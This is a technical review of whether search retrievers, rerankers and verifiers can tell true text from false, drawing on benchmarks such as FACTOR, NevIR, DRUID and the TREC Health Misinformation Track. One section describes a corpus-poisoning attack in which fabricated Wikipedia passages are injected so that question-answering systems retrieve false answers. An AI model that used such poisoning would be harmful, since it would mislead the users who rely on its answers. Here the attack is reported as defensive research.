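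Wu and colleagues compared 12 retrievers and rerankers with the language models that their developers had started from. The base models scored each completion by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where P(wᵢ) is the probability of token i given the ones before it:

Perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ) ]

The base model's answer was the completion with the lowest perplexity. A retriever's answer was the completion whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the prefix's vector, and a reranker's answer was the completion with the highest relevance score. Retrievers and rerankers were also instructed to find the factually correct completion.

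| Base model | Accuracy (%) | Trained from it | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | ReasonIR-8B (retriever) | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 67.4 | Four retrievers | 32.2 to 33.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 62.3 | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct (retriever) | 29.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 51.2 | Two retrievers | 28.3 and 29.3 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 40.0 | KaLM-embedding (retriever) | 24.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 67.3 | FollowIR-7B (reranker) | 48.0 |
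| gemma-2-9B | 66.8 | bge-reranker-v2.5-gemma2 (reranker) | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.4 | mxbai-rerank-large-v2 (reranker) | 39.0 |

Every retriever and reranker did worse than its base model, by 11 to 44 percentage points. The counts of correct answers imply a test of about 4,030 items, the combined size of FACTOR's Wikipedia and news sets. With that many items, guessing would usually score within 1.4 points of 25 percent, so two of the retrievers are indistinguishable from guessing and the other seven are only slightly better.

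Wu and colleagues also tested the best retriever, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, with 1,000 candidates per question by adding 996 completions from other questions to the original four. Its accuracy fell from 33.3 to 26.6 percent, so for about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly, it now ranked a completion from another question first. Guessing would score 0.1 percent, so the retriever was still very good at finding the right topic. Wu and colleagues contrast the 26.6 percent with the base model's 67.4 percent, but the base model appears to have chosen from only four options.

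### Lost or unused knowledge

Wu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes a model lose factual knowledge. But the results could look much the same if the network still had the knowledge but the similarity score didn't use it. All four completions continue the same text on the same topic, so an ideal relevance model would score them almost equally. The instruction to find the correct one changes the task only if the model follows it. A retriever would have to follow it without comparing the options, since it encodes each one separately.

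The base models had a more familiar task, because they were trained to predict the next piece of text and the true completion is the author's own next sentence. A model that had memorised the document could easily pick out the true completion. Muhlgay and colleagues made sure that the models in their study hadn't trained on the test documents, but Wu and colleagues used newer models, which might have. The best older models, of 20 and 66 billion parameters, scored 58.0 percent on the Wikipedia items and 68.1 percent on the news items. Mistral-7B-v0.1, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 67.4 percent on the two sets combined. Its score could be due to better training, having seen the articles, or both.

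So the gap of 11 to 44 points mixes the effect of retrieval training with the effect of a different scoring method. A fairer comparison would extract the facts from both networks in the same way, for instance by training the same simple classifier on each network's internal states. Whatever the cause of the gap, anyone who uses these relevance scores to pick the one true sentence out of four such completions will get a false one more than half the time, regardless of what facts the network encodes.

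FACTOR also measures truth rather than support, because the models get no grounding document. The prefix can't serve as one, since the next sentence of an article normally adds something new. An ideal verifier would label most of the true completions neutral relative to the prefix and reject them along with the false ones. Wu and colleagues tested no trained verifier, so their results don't show that verifiers would beat rerankers at this task. Giving a verifier the original sentence as its document would make the test too easy, because an entailment model selected the false completions for contradicting that sentence.

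The three rerankers beat all nine retrievers, including those built from larger models. The rerankers process the prefix and completion together, which probably helps because some errors conflict with the prefix. For example, one false version of the Donne item changes "his term" to "her term". But errors in pronouns and in the links between events make up less than 8 percent of the Wikipedia and news items, so they can't account for most of the difference. The rerankers may well use some factual knowledge, but not enough to get even half of the items right.

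### Paraphrasing the true completion

To find out how much the models depended on wording, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite true completions to be as dissimilar to the prefix as possible while keeping their meaning. Two of the researchers checked 50 cases and judged the method reliable. The team then retested one retriever and one reranker, each on the items it had originally answered correctly.

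| Model | Correct at first | Still correct after paraphrase | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral (retriever) | 1,343 | 400 | 29.8% |
| FollowIR-7B (reranker) | 1,934 | 856 | 44.3% |

The paper's prose gives about 30 percent for both models, which understates the reranker's result. The reranker is also called mxbai-rerank-large-v2 in the prose but FollowIR-7B in the chart. The chart's label is probably right, because 1,934 correct answers out of 4,030 is 48.0 percent, which is FollowIR's score in the main test.

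A scorer that tracked truth would have kept nearly all of its correct answers, so wording clearly matters a great deal. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 reworded only the true completion to be less similar to the prefix, so the three false ones kept their original advantage in similarity. Many of the first correct answers must also have been close calls or lucky guesses, especially for a retriever that scored only 33 percent, and almost any rewording could have flipped them. Paraphrasing the false completions as well would have separated these effects.

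The paraphrase test didn't include a base model either. Perplexity also depends on wording, and GPT-4.1's sentences are sometimes stilted, so paraphrasing might have turned many of a base model's correct answers into wrong ones too.

Wu and colleagues' further statistical comparison is weak evidence that the models rely on similarity. For every model, the true completion had a higher average score on items the model got right than on items it got wrong. For SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the averages were 0.678 and 0.652. But a model gets an item right when the true completion has the highest score of the four, so selecting those items tends to select high scores. A scorer based on real factual knowledge would show the same pattern.

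### Word matching on real fact-checking evidence

FACTOR's false sentences are artificial, and people don't normally use the first half of an article as a search query. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with BM25 on more natural material. BM25 is an old formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rarer words more weight.

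The fact-checking set, DRUID, has 875 claims with two to five web passages each. Its correct passages, or gold passages, are those that annotators judged sufficient to support or refute the claim. The other two sets are Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages, and LitQA2, which has 124 questions about biology papers. The table gives precision at rank 1 in percent. The DRUID query was the claim alone, except in the last column, where it was the question "Is the following claim accurate?", followed by the claim and the name of whoever made it.

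| Reranker | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46 | 67 | 66 | 68 |
| Jina turbo | 56 | 61 | 69 | 72 |
| Jina base | 68 | 65 | 65 | 72 |
| Cohere | 65 | 76 | 68 | 69 |
| BGE | 68 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 51 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 50 | 73 | 83 |

On Natural Questions every reranker beat BM25, some by a wide margin. On DRUID the best were only seven points ahead, and three of the six were within three points of BM25, which is close to sampling error for 875 claims. About half of the passages are gold, so a random choice would already score roughly 50 percent. (The GPT-4o models' poor results on LitQA2 probably come from its long lists of passages, which they had to process in pieces.)

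Hagström and colleagues traced many of the errors to misleading word overlap. For each claim, they subtracted the BM25 score of the best insufficient passage from that of the best gold passage. For a fifth of DRUID, this difference was below −0.5, meaning that an insufficient passage matched the claim's words clearly better than any gold passage did. BM25 scored zero on these claims by construction, and the six rerankers scored 10 to 34 percent. On the other four-fifths, the rerankers scored 77 to 85 percent, about the same as BM25's 83 percent.

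DRUID used a Cohere reranker to collect its passages. That step had probably removed many passages that any decent reranker would reject, so BM25 had an easier set to rank than it would in a real search. The comparison therefore understates what a reranker adds to the whole pipeline, although the errors on misleading passages are still real.

Turning the claim into a question raised GPT-4o's score by ten points and BGE's by four, so using a bare claim as the query seems to cause part of the problem. A passage that repeats a claim matches it very well but may contain nothing that shows whether it is true.

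DRUID tests whether a reranker can find evidence worth passing to a verifier, which would still have to determine what that evidence shows. It doesn't test whether rerankers prefer true passages, because a false article that appeared to establish a claim would count as gold, just like an accurate article that refuted it.

### Fake passages in the search collection

*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) tested the situation that matters most for retrieval-augmented generation, in which one collection contains both true and false passages. The experiment added altered copies of Wikipedia passages to a collection of one million real ones. Crowd workers wrote some of the copies, and the language model BART produced others by replacing names and phrases. In the most harmful version, BART replaced the exact words that answered the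 test questions.

A later revision of the paper tests BM25 against ColBERT-V2, a neural retriever that compares the query and passage token by token. Pan and colleagues trained ColBERT-V2 further on the test's subject matter, using random passages as negatives, so this training did not teach it to separate real passages from altered ones. The next table shows how often the real passage ranked first, how often a passage with a fabricated answer did, and how often the question-answering model then gave exactly the right answer.

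| Collection and retriever | Real passage first (%) | Fabricated answer first (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, BM25 | 57.5 | – | 62.3 |
| Clean, ColBERT-V2 | 59.3 | – | 67.5 |
| Crowd-written fakes, BM25 | 47.2 | 7.1 | 58.2 |
| Crowd-written fakes, ColBERT-V2 | 42.0 | 11.1 | 59.0 |
| Targeted fakes, BM25 | 15.0 | 46.6 | 29.5 |
| Targeted fakes, ColBERT-V2 | 16.9 | 47.3 | 28.9 |

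ColBERT lost a larger share of its correct answers than BM25 in all five kinds of polluted collection. Pan and colleagues suggest that a retriever that is better at finding relevant text is also better at finding relevant false text. The results with crowd-written fakes fit this explanation, but some rankings don't. With targeted fakes, ColBERT still put the real passage first slightly more often than BM25. When the collection contained all the untargeted fakes together, ColBERT put a fabricated answer first slightly less often than BM25.

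The more robust result is that neither retriever offered much protection against targeted fakes. People struggled with them too. In a separate test with 500 questions, crowd workers answered 87 percent correctly when the real passage appeared beside unrelated ones, but only 69 percent when it appeared beside altered copies of itself. Both retrievers are now old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current search systems.

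### Negation

A relevance model that misses a "not" can treat a passage as support for the opposite of what it means. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ mainly in a negation. In one pair, one passage has cheaper steel replacing nickel coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", and the other has it replacing them there too. Crowd workers wrote one query for each passage and couldn't use any word that appeared in only one passage of the pair, so word matching was almost useless.

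A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random ranking would get credit 25 percent of the time. A model that ignores the negation usually does much worse, because it puts the same passage first both times and gets no credit. Three people each ranked ten pairs and made no mistakes.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer models. All the results below come from that study. The last four are for models that received both passages at once and wrote out a ranking.

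| Model | Parameters | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a word-matching formula | – | 2.0 |
| nli-deberta-v3-base, trained on entailment | 184 million | 30.2 |
| qnli-electra-base, trained on question entailment | 110 million | 34.1 |
| MonoT5-base, trained on relevance | 223 million | 34.9 |
| MonoT5-3B, trained on relevance | 2.85 billion | 50.6 |
| RankLlama | 7 billion | 31.6 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 568 million | 43.5 |
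| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | 278 million | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 36.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 7 billion | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 70.1 |
| o3-mini | Undisclosed | 77.3 |

This is one of the few tests to include both models trained on entailment and models trained on relevance. Weller and colleagues note that the entailment-trained models generally did better than those trained on MS MARCO, which they suggest contains little negation. The advantage holds among the smallest models, but MonoT5-base matched the best entailment model and larger versions of MonoT5 easily beat it. The test is also a poor fit for some entailment models, because it gives them a question where they expect a statement. It therefore provides little evidence of how well verifiers such as MiniCheck would handle a negated claim.

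Larger models didn't always do better. RankLlama did worse than MonoT5-base despite having about 30 times as many parameters, while the small Jina model beat every other model except GPT-4o and o3-mini. Van den Elsen and colleagues guess that Jina trained on more or better examples of negation, but its developers haven't disclosed its training data.

Training on NevIR raised MonoT5-base's accuracy on it from 34.9 to about 71 percent. This training can damage ordinary search, depending on when it stops. When the researchers chose the stopping point by NevIR accuracy alone, MonoT5's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage) was 0.16. When they used results on both NevIR and MS MARCO, it was 0.30, with no loss on NevIR. MonoT5 also improved on ExcluIR, a separate set of queries that ask to exclude something, but the other three kinds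 of model did not. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute this to MonoT5's size and its joint processing of query and passage. Size is an unlikely reason, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was far larger and did not improve on ExcluIR.

For retrievers, *NSFL* (2026) describes a correction that needs no further training. If q₁ is the plain query and q₂ the negated one, it replaces the score for q₂ and passage d with:

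New score(q₂, d) = 2 × S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

Suppose the first passage scores 0.80 for the plain query and 0.79 for the negated one, while the second scores 0.78 and 0.785. The original scores rank the first passage higher for both queries. The corrected scores for the negated query are 0.78 for the first passage and 0.79 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. *NSFL* reports gains of 19 to 25 percent in pairs ranked correctly for both queries, which suggests that the vectors contain a little information about the negation. But the formula needs both versions of the query, and a real user supplies only one.

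NevIR tests careful reading, and a model can do well on it without any preference for truth. Many of the edited passages are false because they reverse what a real article stated, yet the edited passage is the correct result for one query in each pair. A model that always ranked the true passage first would get these pairs wrong.

### Rerankers built on reasoning models

OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored highest in the table, seven points above GPT-4o. GPT-4o closed nearly all of that gap, reaching 76.9 percent, when its prompt included five solved examples. Neither model is current, so the best large models can probably now score higher than 77 percent.

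In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen3-14B, in its reasoning mode. They placed the NevIR passages among other search results and reranked the top 20 for each query. Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4 on how well it met the query's conditions, and tied passages stayed in their original search order. It got 59.0 percent of pairs right, compared with 43.4 percent for bge-reranker-v2-m3 and 10.8 percent for the original search order. The BGE figure is almost the same as in van den Elsen and colleagues' study, although Bian and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with published ones.

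Qwen gave the two passages equal grades in 27 percent of queries, and these ties produced 61 percent of its errors. When the grades differed, the right passage had the higher grade 92 percent of the time. In most of the ties, both passages received a 4, the grade for a passage that explicitly meets every condition, even though only one did. The reasoning usually helped when it identified the difference between the passages, but it often missed that difference entirely. NevIR has been public since 2023, so its pairs may also have been in the training data for Qwen or BGE.

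The same study shows why a reranker shouldn't be judged only by how it orders the two passages in a pair. A small ranking model trained only on such pairs put the right passage above its twin in 56.6 percent of queries, up from 52.3 percent for the original order. But it also pushed both passages far down the list. The right one was among the top three results for only 31 percent of queries, down from 86 percent, so a generator given only those results would usually have missed it. Reranking with Qwen or BGE improved both measures.

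Developers have also trained reasoning rerankers for search. *Rank1* (2025) used more than 600,000 examples of reasoning from the R1 model, all for queries from MS MARCO, so its training examples concern relevance rather than truth. This approach is also slow. According to *ReasonIR* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1 can take a few hundred times as long as the ReasonIR-8B retriever. Bian and colleagues' Qwen run took about 6.5 hours on one graphics card, while BGE scored a similar set of passages in about six minutes, though the two timings don't cover exactly the same work.

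Newer rerankers handle negation better. The reasoning models score between 59 and 77 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for the best model in the original study. There is much less evidence on whether they can tell true text from false. ReasonIR-8B, a retriever trained for queries that require reasoning, scored no better than guessing on FACTOR, but it does not write out any reasoning when it scores a passage. Wu and colleagues did not test any rerankers that write out their reasoning, so their results of 39 to 48 percent may not apply to those models.

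## Search trials with misinformation and contested claims

Researchers wrote or generated the false text in most of the controlled tests. Real searches also return pages by people who believe false claims, and those pages can be detailed, readable and on topic. From 2019 to 2022, TREC's yearly Health Misinformation Track (called the Decision Track in 2019) used such pages to measure how well search systems ranked correct medical information above incorrect information. Other researchers have since trained rerankers on signals from verifiers and similar models, and tested them on claims that need fact-checking.

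### How the track scored a ranking

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) describes a collection of more than a billion English web pages and 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organisers looked up each answer in a credible source and labelled 25 treatments helpful and 25 unhelpful, including ice on a burn among the unhelpful ones.

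NIST's assessors graded pages for usefulness and credibility, and recorded whether each useful page supported the treatment, advised against it or did neither. They were told not to refer to the organisers' answer. The organisers worked out correctness afterwards, counting a page as correct if it supported a helpful treatment or advised against an unhelpful one, and incorrect if it did the reverse. Correctness therefore means agreement with the organisers' source, which is a reasonable stand-in for truth only where medical opinion is settled. The assessors had time for 35 of the 50 questions and found no harmful pages for three of those.

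The judgements give an order of preference. Very useful, correct pages with excellent credibility come first. Neutral pages rank below all the correct ones, and useless pages rank below neutral ones. Incorrect pages come last, and those with excellent credibility are the worst. Standard search measures can't represent the bottom of this order because they score an incorrect page at least as high as an irrelevant one.

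The track instead uses compatibility, a measure by Clarke, Smucker and Vtyurina that compares a system's ranking R with an ideal ranking I. It is based on rank-biased overlap:

Overlap(R, I) = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × |R_d ∩ I_d| / d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

Here R_d and I_d are the top d pages of each ranking, and p is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives lower ranks less weight. If the ideal ranking starts with pages A, B and C and the system returns A, X and B, the two rankings share 1 of 1 page at depth 1, 1 of 2 at depth 2 and 2 of 3 at depth 3. Pages at the same preference level can appear in any order, so there are usually many ideal rankings. Compatibility is the overlap with the closest one.

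The track uses the same measure to compute two scores for every run (one system's set of rankings). The helpful score compares the run with an ideal ranking of correct and neutral pages. The harmful score compares it with a ranking of the incorrect pages, worst first. A good run has a high helpful score and a low harmful one, and the difference between them summarizes the result. Neither score is a share of the results, so a harmful score of 0.15 does not mean that 15 percent of the pages were harmful.

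### Relevance rerankers and harmful pages

Pradeep, Ma, Nogueira and Lin reported in *Vera* (2021) that rerankers trained on MS MARCO, which contains mostly credible text, "might also promote harmful misinformation". Their University of Waterloo team used a version of monoT5, the reranker family from the negation tests, with about 3 billion parameters. The table compares this reranker with the team's BM25 runs in three years of the track. None of these runs used the correct answers.

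| Year and collection | BM25, helpful | BM25, harmful | monoT5, helpful | monoT5, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, news sites | 0.368 | 0.120 | 0.440 | 0.113 |
| 2021, web pages | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| 2022, web pages | 0.199 | 0.149 | 0.276 | 0.194 |

Scores from different years aren't comparable because the questions and judging rules changed. Within each year, reranking clearly raised the helpful score. It also raised the harmful score by 24 percent in 2021 and 30 percent in 2022, but lowered it slightly in 2020. The 2020 questions were all about COVID-19, and the collection held only news articles from the first four months of that year, so the supply of harmful pages may have been quite different.

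The increases are to be expected from a model that scores relevance. A BM25 list contains many pages that share words with the question but don't answer it, and the reranker replaces them with pages that answer it, correctly or incorrectly.

The summary measure, the helpful score minus the harmful score, can hide how much harmful material a run returns. In 2021, the monoT5 run had the highest difference, 0.043, among the fully automatic runs, which had neither the correct answers nor human help. Two others came within 0.003 of it with much less harmful material. One combined separate models for usefulness, supportiveness and credibility, and scored 0.137 for helpful and 0.095 for harmful material. The other used plain BM25 on a curated collection of health sites, and scored 0.164 and 0.123. Choosing sources by credibility is thus a partial substitute for knowing the answer, although some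 pages on credible sites in the track were also incorrect.

### Vera with the correct answer supplied

Vera, the Waterloo team's remedy, is a label-prediction model that runs after the reranker. (It is unrelated to a later model of the same name that judges how plausible a statement is without a document.) *H2oloo at TREC 2020* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version, which takes a question and the most relevant segment of a page and outputs "true", "weak" or "false". Its training labels came from assessors' judgments in the 2019 track: "true" for pages that presented the treatment as effective, "false" for pages that presented it as ineffective, and "weak" for inconclusive or irrelevant pages. These are close to the usual entailment labels, so Vera is in effect a verifier for one kind of claim, that a treatment works.

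Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, give the later scoring formula. If t and f are the probabilities of "true" and "false" for a page, and λ sets the weight of relevance, then:

Score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (t − f) if the correct answer is yes

Score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (f − t) if the correct answer is no

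Vera estimates what each page recommends, and the supplied answer determines which recommendation raises a page's score. Suppose a page recommending ice for burns has t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and a page warning against it has t = 0.1 and f = 0.7. Since the correct answer is no, the second term is −0.7 for the first page and +0.6 for the second. If the supplied answer were yes, the same model outputs would give +0.7 and −0.6, and the harmful page would move up.

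In the 2020 trial, the team first reworded each question as a statement of the correct answer, which by itself lowered monoT5's harmful score from 0.113 to 0.075. Reranking those results with the label model lowered it further, to 0.015, but also reduced the helpful score from 0.511 to 0.449. Averaging the two models' scores recovered most of that loss, giving a helpful score of 0.490 and a harmful score of 0.016. As Pradeep and colleagues point out, a low harmful score alone doesn't show that a system finds helpful pages, because one that returned only irrelevant pages would score 0. The averaged run had the largest difference between helpful and harmful scores in the track, 68 percent above the next team's.

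The 2021 trial had the same design but used web pages. In NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results*, mt5, the run that used only relevance, has a helpful score of 0.203 and a harmful score of 0.153, while vera0, the run that ranked by Vera's labels alone, has 0.254 and 0.031. The next table uses the track overview, which leaves out the three questions without harmful pages, so its helpful scores for these two runs are slightly lower.

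| 2021 run | Had the correct answer | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| mt5 (relevance only) | No | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| mt5_r (relevance, question reworded to state the answer) | Yes | 0.267 | 0.093 |
| vera0 (Vera's labels only) | Yes | 0.247 | 0.031 |
| vera_mt5_0.5 (relevance and Vera, equal weights) | Yes | 0.297 | 0.038 |
| WatSMC-Correct (people searching for correct pages) | Yes | 0.264 | 0.055 |

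Vera0 cut the harmful score by 80 percent on real pages while finding more helpful material than mt5. The best combined run scored higher than people who searched by hand, but they had limited time and didn't sort their pages by credibility, which the measure rewards.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the combined run outperforms mt5 because it promotes correct pages and demotes incorrect ones, though much of that ability doesn't need Vera. The difference between helpful and harmful scores rose from 0.043 for mt5 to 0.259 for the combined run, and mt5_r, which has no label model, already reached 0.174. So about 60 percent of the improvement came from putting the correct answer in the query. A relevance model given "Ice does not help a burn" will tend to favour pages that make the same statement. This preference for matching words, which caused errors when rerankers were used on fact-checking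 evidence, helps here because the query already states the correct answer.

Vera still lowers the harmful score much further than rewording does. These runs therefore show that a small model can sort real web pages by whether they agree with a known answer, but they can't show that it can find the answer itself.

### Predicting the answer

*Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial whose organizers withheld the answers until the evaluation was over. The trial had 50 new questions, such as "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", and the answer was yes for half of them and no for the other half. In a separate task, systems had to predict the answers.

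To use Vera as a predictor, the team ran it on the 50 pages that the relevance reranker ranked highest and averaged its probabilities of "true" and "false" across those pages. The prediction was yes if the average for "true" was higher. The table converts the published rates into numbers of questions.

| Predictor | Correct on 25 "yes" questions | Correct on 25 "no" questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
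| Vera | 21 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-3 | 19 | 24 | 86% |
| Average of Vera and GPT-3 | 20 | 24 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 22 | 25 | 94% |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 24 | 23 | 94% |
| People using Google | 22 | 25 | 94% |

Vera answered yes to 12 of the 25 questions about treatments that don't work, a false positive rate of 48 percent, which is barely better than chance. Its accuracy across all 50 questions was 68 percent, but with so few questions the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

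Most of the other predictors that relied on search results also leaned towards yes. One fetched the top web result and checked whether its best passage fitted the positive or the negative version of the answer. It got 24 of the "yes" questions right but only 7 of the "no" questions. A likely reason is that people who write about a useless treatment are often recommending it, so the pages that match the question best are a biased sample. If so, reading each page more accurately wouldn't remove the error.

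The decision threshold was also part of the problem. NIST reports an ROC AUC of 0.82 for Vera, so its scores separated the two kinds of question better than its accuracy suggests. Requiring a clear majority for "true" would probably have corrected some of the false positives, though the team would have needed other labelled questions to choose that threshold fairly.

GPT-3 received no web pages and answered from what it had learned in training. Its prompt contained solved examples from earlier tracks, and it did much better than Vera on the "no" questions. The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after the track had ended, but with the prompt it had written beforehand. All three models are far behind current ones, so 94 percent is no longer a good estimate of how well a large model can answer such questions.

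For the ranking task, the team gave Vera the answers that GPT-3 had predicted, according to NIST's *Runs*. The closest relevance-only match is the run hm22.mt5, which applied the same reranker to the same original questions. NIST reports a helpful score of 0.284 and a harmful score of 0.194 for that run, compared with 0.321 and 0.116 when Vera was added with λ at 0.95. For questions that had any harmful pages, the average number of incorrect pages in the top ten fell from 2.2 to 1.5, a useful but incomplete reduction.

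The team also submitted runs in which it deliberately reversed GPT-3's answers. Below are the overview's figures for these runs and the matching runs with the original answers. In all four runs, GPT-3 had reworded the question as a statement of the answer used, whether original or reversed.

| 2022 run | Answers used | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 on the reworded question | GPT-3's | 0.331 | 0.126 |
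| monoT5 on the reworded question | Reversed | 0.218 | 0.270 |
| Vera alone | GPT-3's | 0.292 | 0.097 |
| Vera alone | Reversed | 0.109 | 0.279 |

When the answers were reversed, both systems favoured misinformation, and Vera did so more strongly. Its harmful score nearly tripled and was well above that of the relevance-only run. Nothing in the pages led either model to correct for a wrong answer. The same should happen on any individual question whose predicted answer is wrong.

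Pradeep and Lin show that the combination of Vera and monoT5 works better with more accurate predicted answers. The difference between helpful and harmful scores was 0.090 for monoT5 alone, 0.222 with GPT-3's answers, 0.264 with GPT-4's and 0.281 with the correct ones. Answers from a large model therefore gave most of the possible gain. With every answer correct, the harmful score was still 0.080, so either Vera scored some pages wrongly or their relevance scores outweighed Vera's.

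The Waterloo team submitted no run in which Vera ranked pages using only its own predicted answers. A different Waterloo group came closer to testing small models. It used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict answers from retrieved passages, then reranked pages partly by whether they agreed with those answers. This run had a helpful score of 0.246 and a harmful score of 0.153, compared with 0.242 and 0.194 for the group's relevance-only run. The predictions were only 66 percent accurate. A weak predictor can therefore make a ranking somewhat safer, but the evidence is one pair of runs on 37 questions, and the two runs also differed in how passages were extracted.

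### Evidence rerankers for fact-checking

A fact-checker's search, by contrast, should find pages that help settle a claim, whether they support or refute it, so reranking them doesn't require knowing in advance whether the claim is true.

Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, trained the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker (CFR) on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that annotators had broken into questions and answered from web pages. For the claim that Donald Trump's COVID-19 treatment was developed from fetal tissue, one question was how the drug was developed. The untrained model ranked a passage about clinical trials first, while CFR's top passage explained that the drug's antibodies came from genetically modified mice and from people. CFR encodes the query and the passage separately, as a retriever does, but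 it is used to reorder about 500 passages from a web search.

The training labels came from two sources. GPT-4 judged whether each passage was relevant to answering the question. It also wrote an answer from each passage, and a separate model, LERC, scored how well that answer matched the annotators' answer. Passages whose answers matched closely were labeled positive. The final training set covered 1,229 questions, with an average of 5.6 positive and 8.4 negative passages each.

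In the final version of Sriram and colleagues' training data, a passage that answers the question falsely can be a positive and is unlikely to be a negative, because all the negatives are passages that GPT-4 had called irrelevant without seeing the annotators' answer. The answer-matching signal might have helped teach a model to reject false answers, since a passage with a false answer should score badly. Sriram and colleagues at first used low-scoring passages as negatives, but found that many were relevant.

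CFR starts from Contriever, which was not trained on labelled searches. A version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, also in the table, is the fairer relevance baseline. All scores come from 200 AVeriTeC examples.

| Model | First passage relevant, according to GPT-4 | Annotators' evidence in the top 10 | Correct verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| Contriever | 54% | 50% | 54% |
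| Contriever trained on MS MARCO | 55% | 45% | 59% |
| CFR | 62% | 59% | 60% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points in verdict accuracy is over the untrained Contriever. Over the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, the gain is one point, or two examples out of 200, which is well within chance. The improvement in GPT-4's relevance ratings is partly circular because the same prompt produced many of the training labels. The strongest result for CFR is that it ranked the annotators' own evidence in the top ten 14 points more often than the MS MARCO model did. On FEVER, again with 200 examples, CFR's verdict accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 61 percent for the MS MARCO model.

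Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025), in *+VeriRel*, use a verifier's output directly. Their aim is to separate passages that merely share a claim's topic from those that contain evidence about it. For the claim that COVID-19 patients often take ibuprofen for headaches, a statement that ibuprofen treats headaches is relevant but settles nothing about those patients. For each claim and document, a verifier called MultiVerS gives probabilities of support, refutation and not enough information. The training target combines two of these with monoT5's relevance score:

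Evidence score = P(support) + P(refute)

Target = ½ × evidence score + ½ × relevance score

Documents that annotators marked as evidence get a target of 1 instead. SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, then learns to predict the target, so the system doesn't have to run the verifier on every document during a search.

The evidence score equals 1 minus the probability of "not enough information". For the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, both the Ottawa passage and the Lake Ontario passage should score near 1. Vera's formula separates the two passages by subtracting one probability from the other, but this requires knowing the answer. +VeriRel's formula adds the probabilities, so it doesn't require the answer, but it also doesn't favor either passage.

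All training used SciFact, which has 809 training claims and 5,183 scientific abstracts. The tests used held-out SciFact claims, an extension of SciFact with 500,000 abstracts, and Check-COVID, which has 1,504 claims about COVID-19. The table shows the percentage of the annotated evidence documents that each reranker placed first or in the top five. The middle row is for the same SciBERT model trained without the verifier's signal.

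| Reranker | SciFact, first | SciFact, top 5 | SciFact-Open, first | SciFact-Open, top 5 | Check-COVID, first | Check-COVID, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5-3B | 55.0 | 78.5 | 11.2 | 39.4 | 58.3 | 82.1 |
| SciBERT, relevance only | 57.9 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 35.5 | 43.1 | 71.2 |
| +VeriRel | 62.2 | 82.3 | 11.6 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 86.9 |

Comparing +VeriRel with the middle row isolates the verifier's contribution. +VeriRel scores higher in every column, by almost 16 points for the top five on Check-COVID. Against monoT5, a model more than 20 times larger, its results are good but less consistent than Deng and colleagues suggest. It was slightly behind on SciFact-Open for the top three and top ten, and behind on Check-COVID for the first result. They attribute the Check-COVID loss to incomplete labels, since annotators marked evidence in only one document per claim and a reranker gets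 no credit for finding another document with evidence. That is plausible, but monoT5 was scored against the same labels.

Of the three verifiers tested, the one that gave the best training signal was the worst at verification. It was trained with 5 negatives per claim and had an F1 score of 54, compared with 67 for the one trained with 20. It found more of the evidence but also passed more documents that weren't evidence. These false positives probably matter less for a reranker, which only has to bring good candidates to the top, than for a verifier whose verdict is final.

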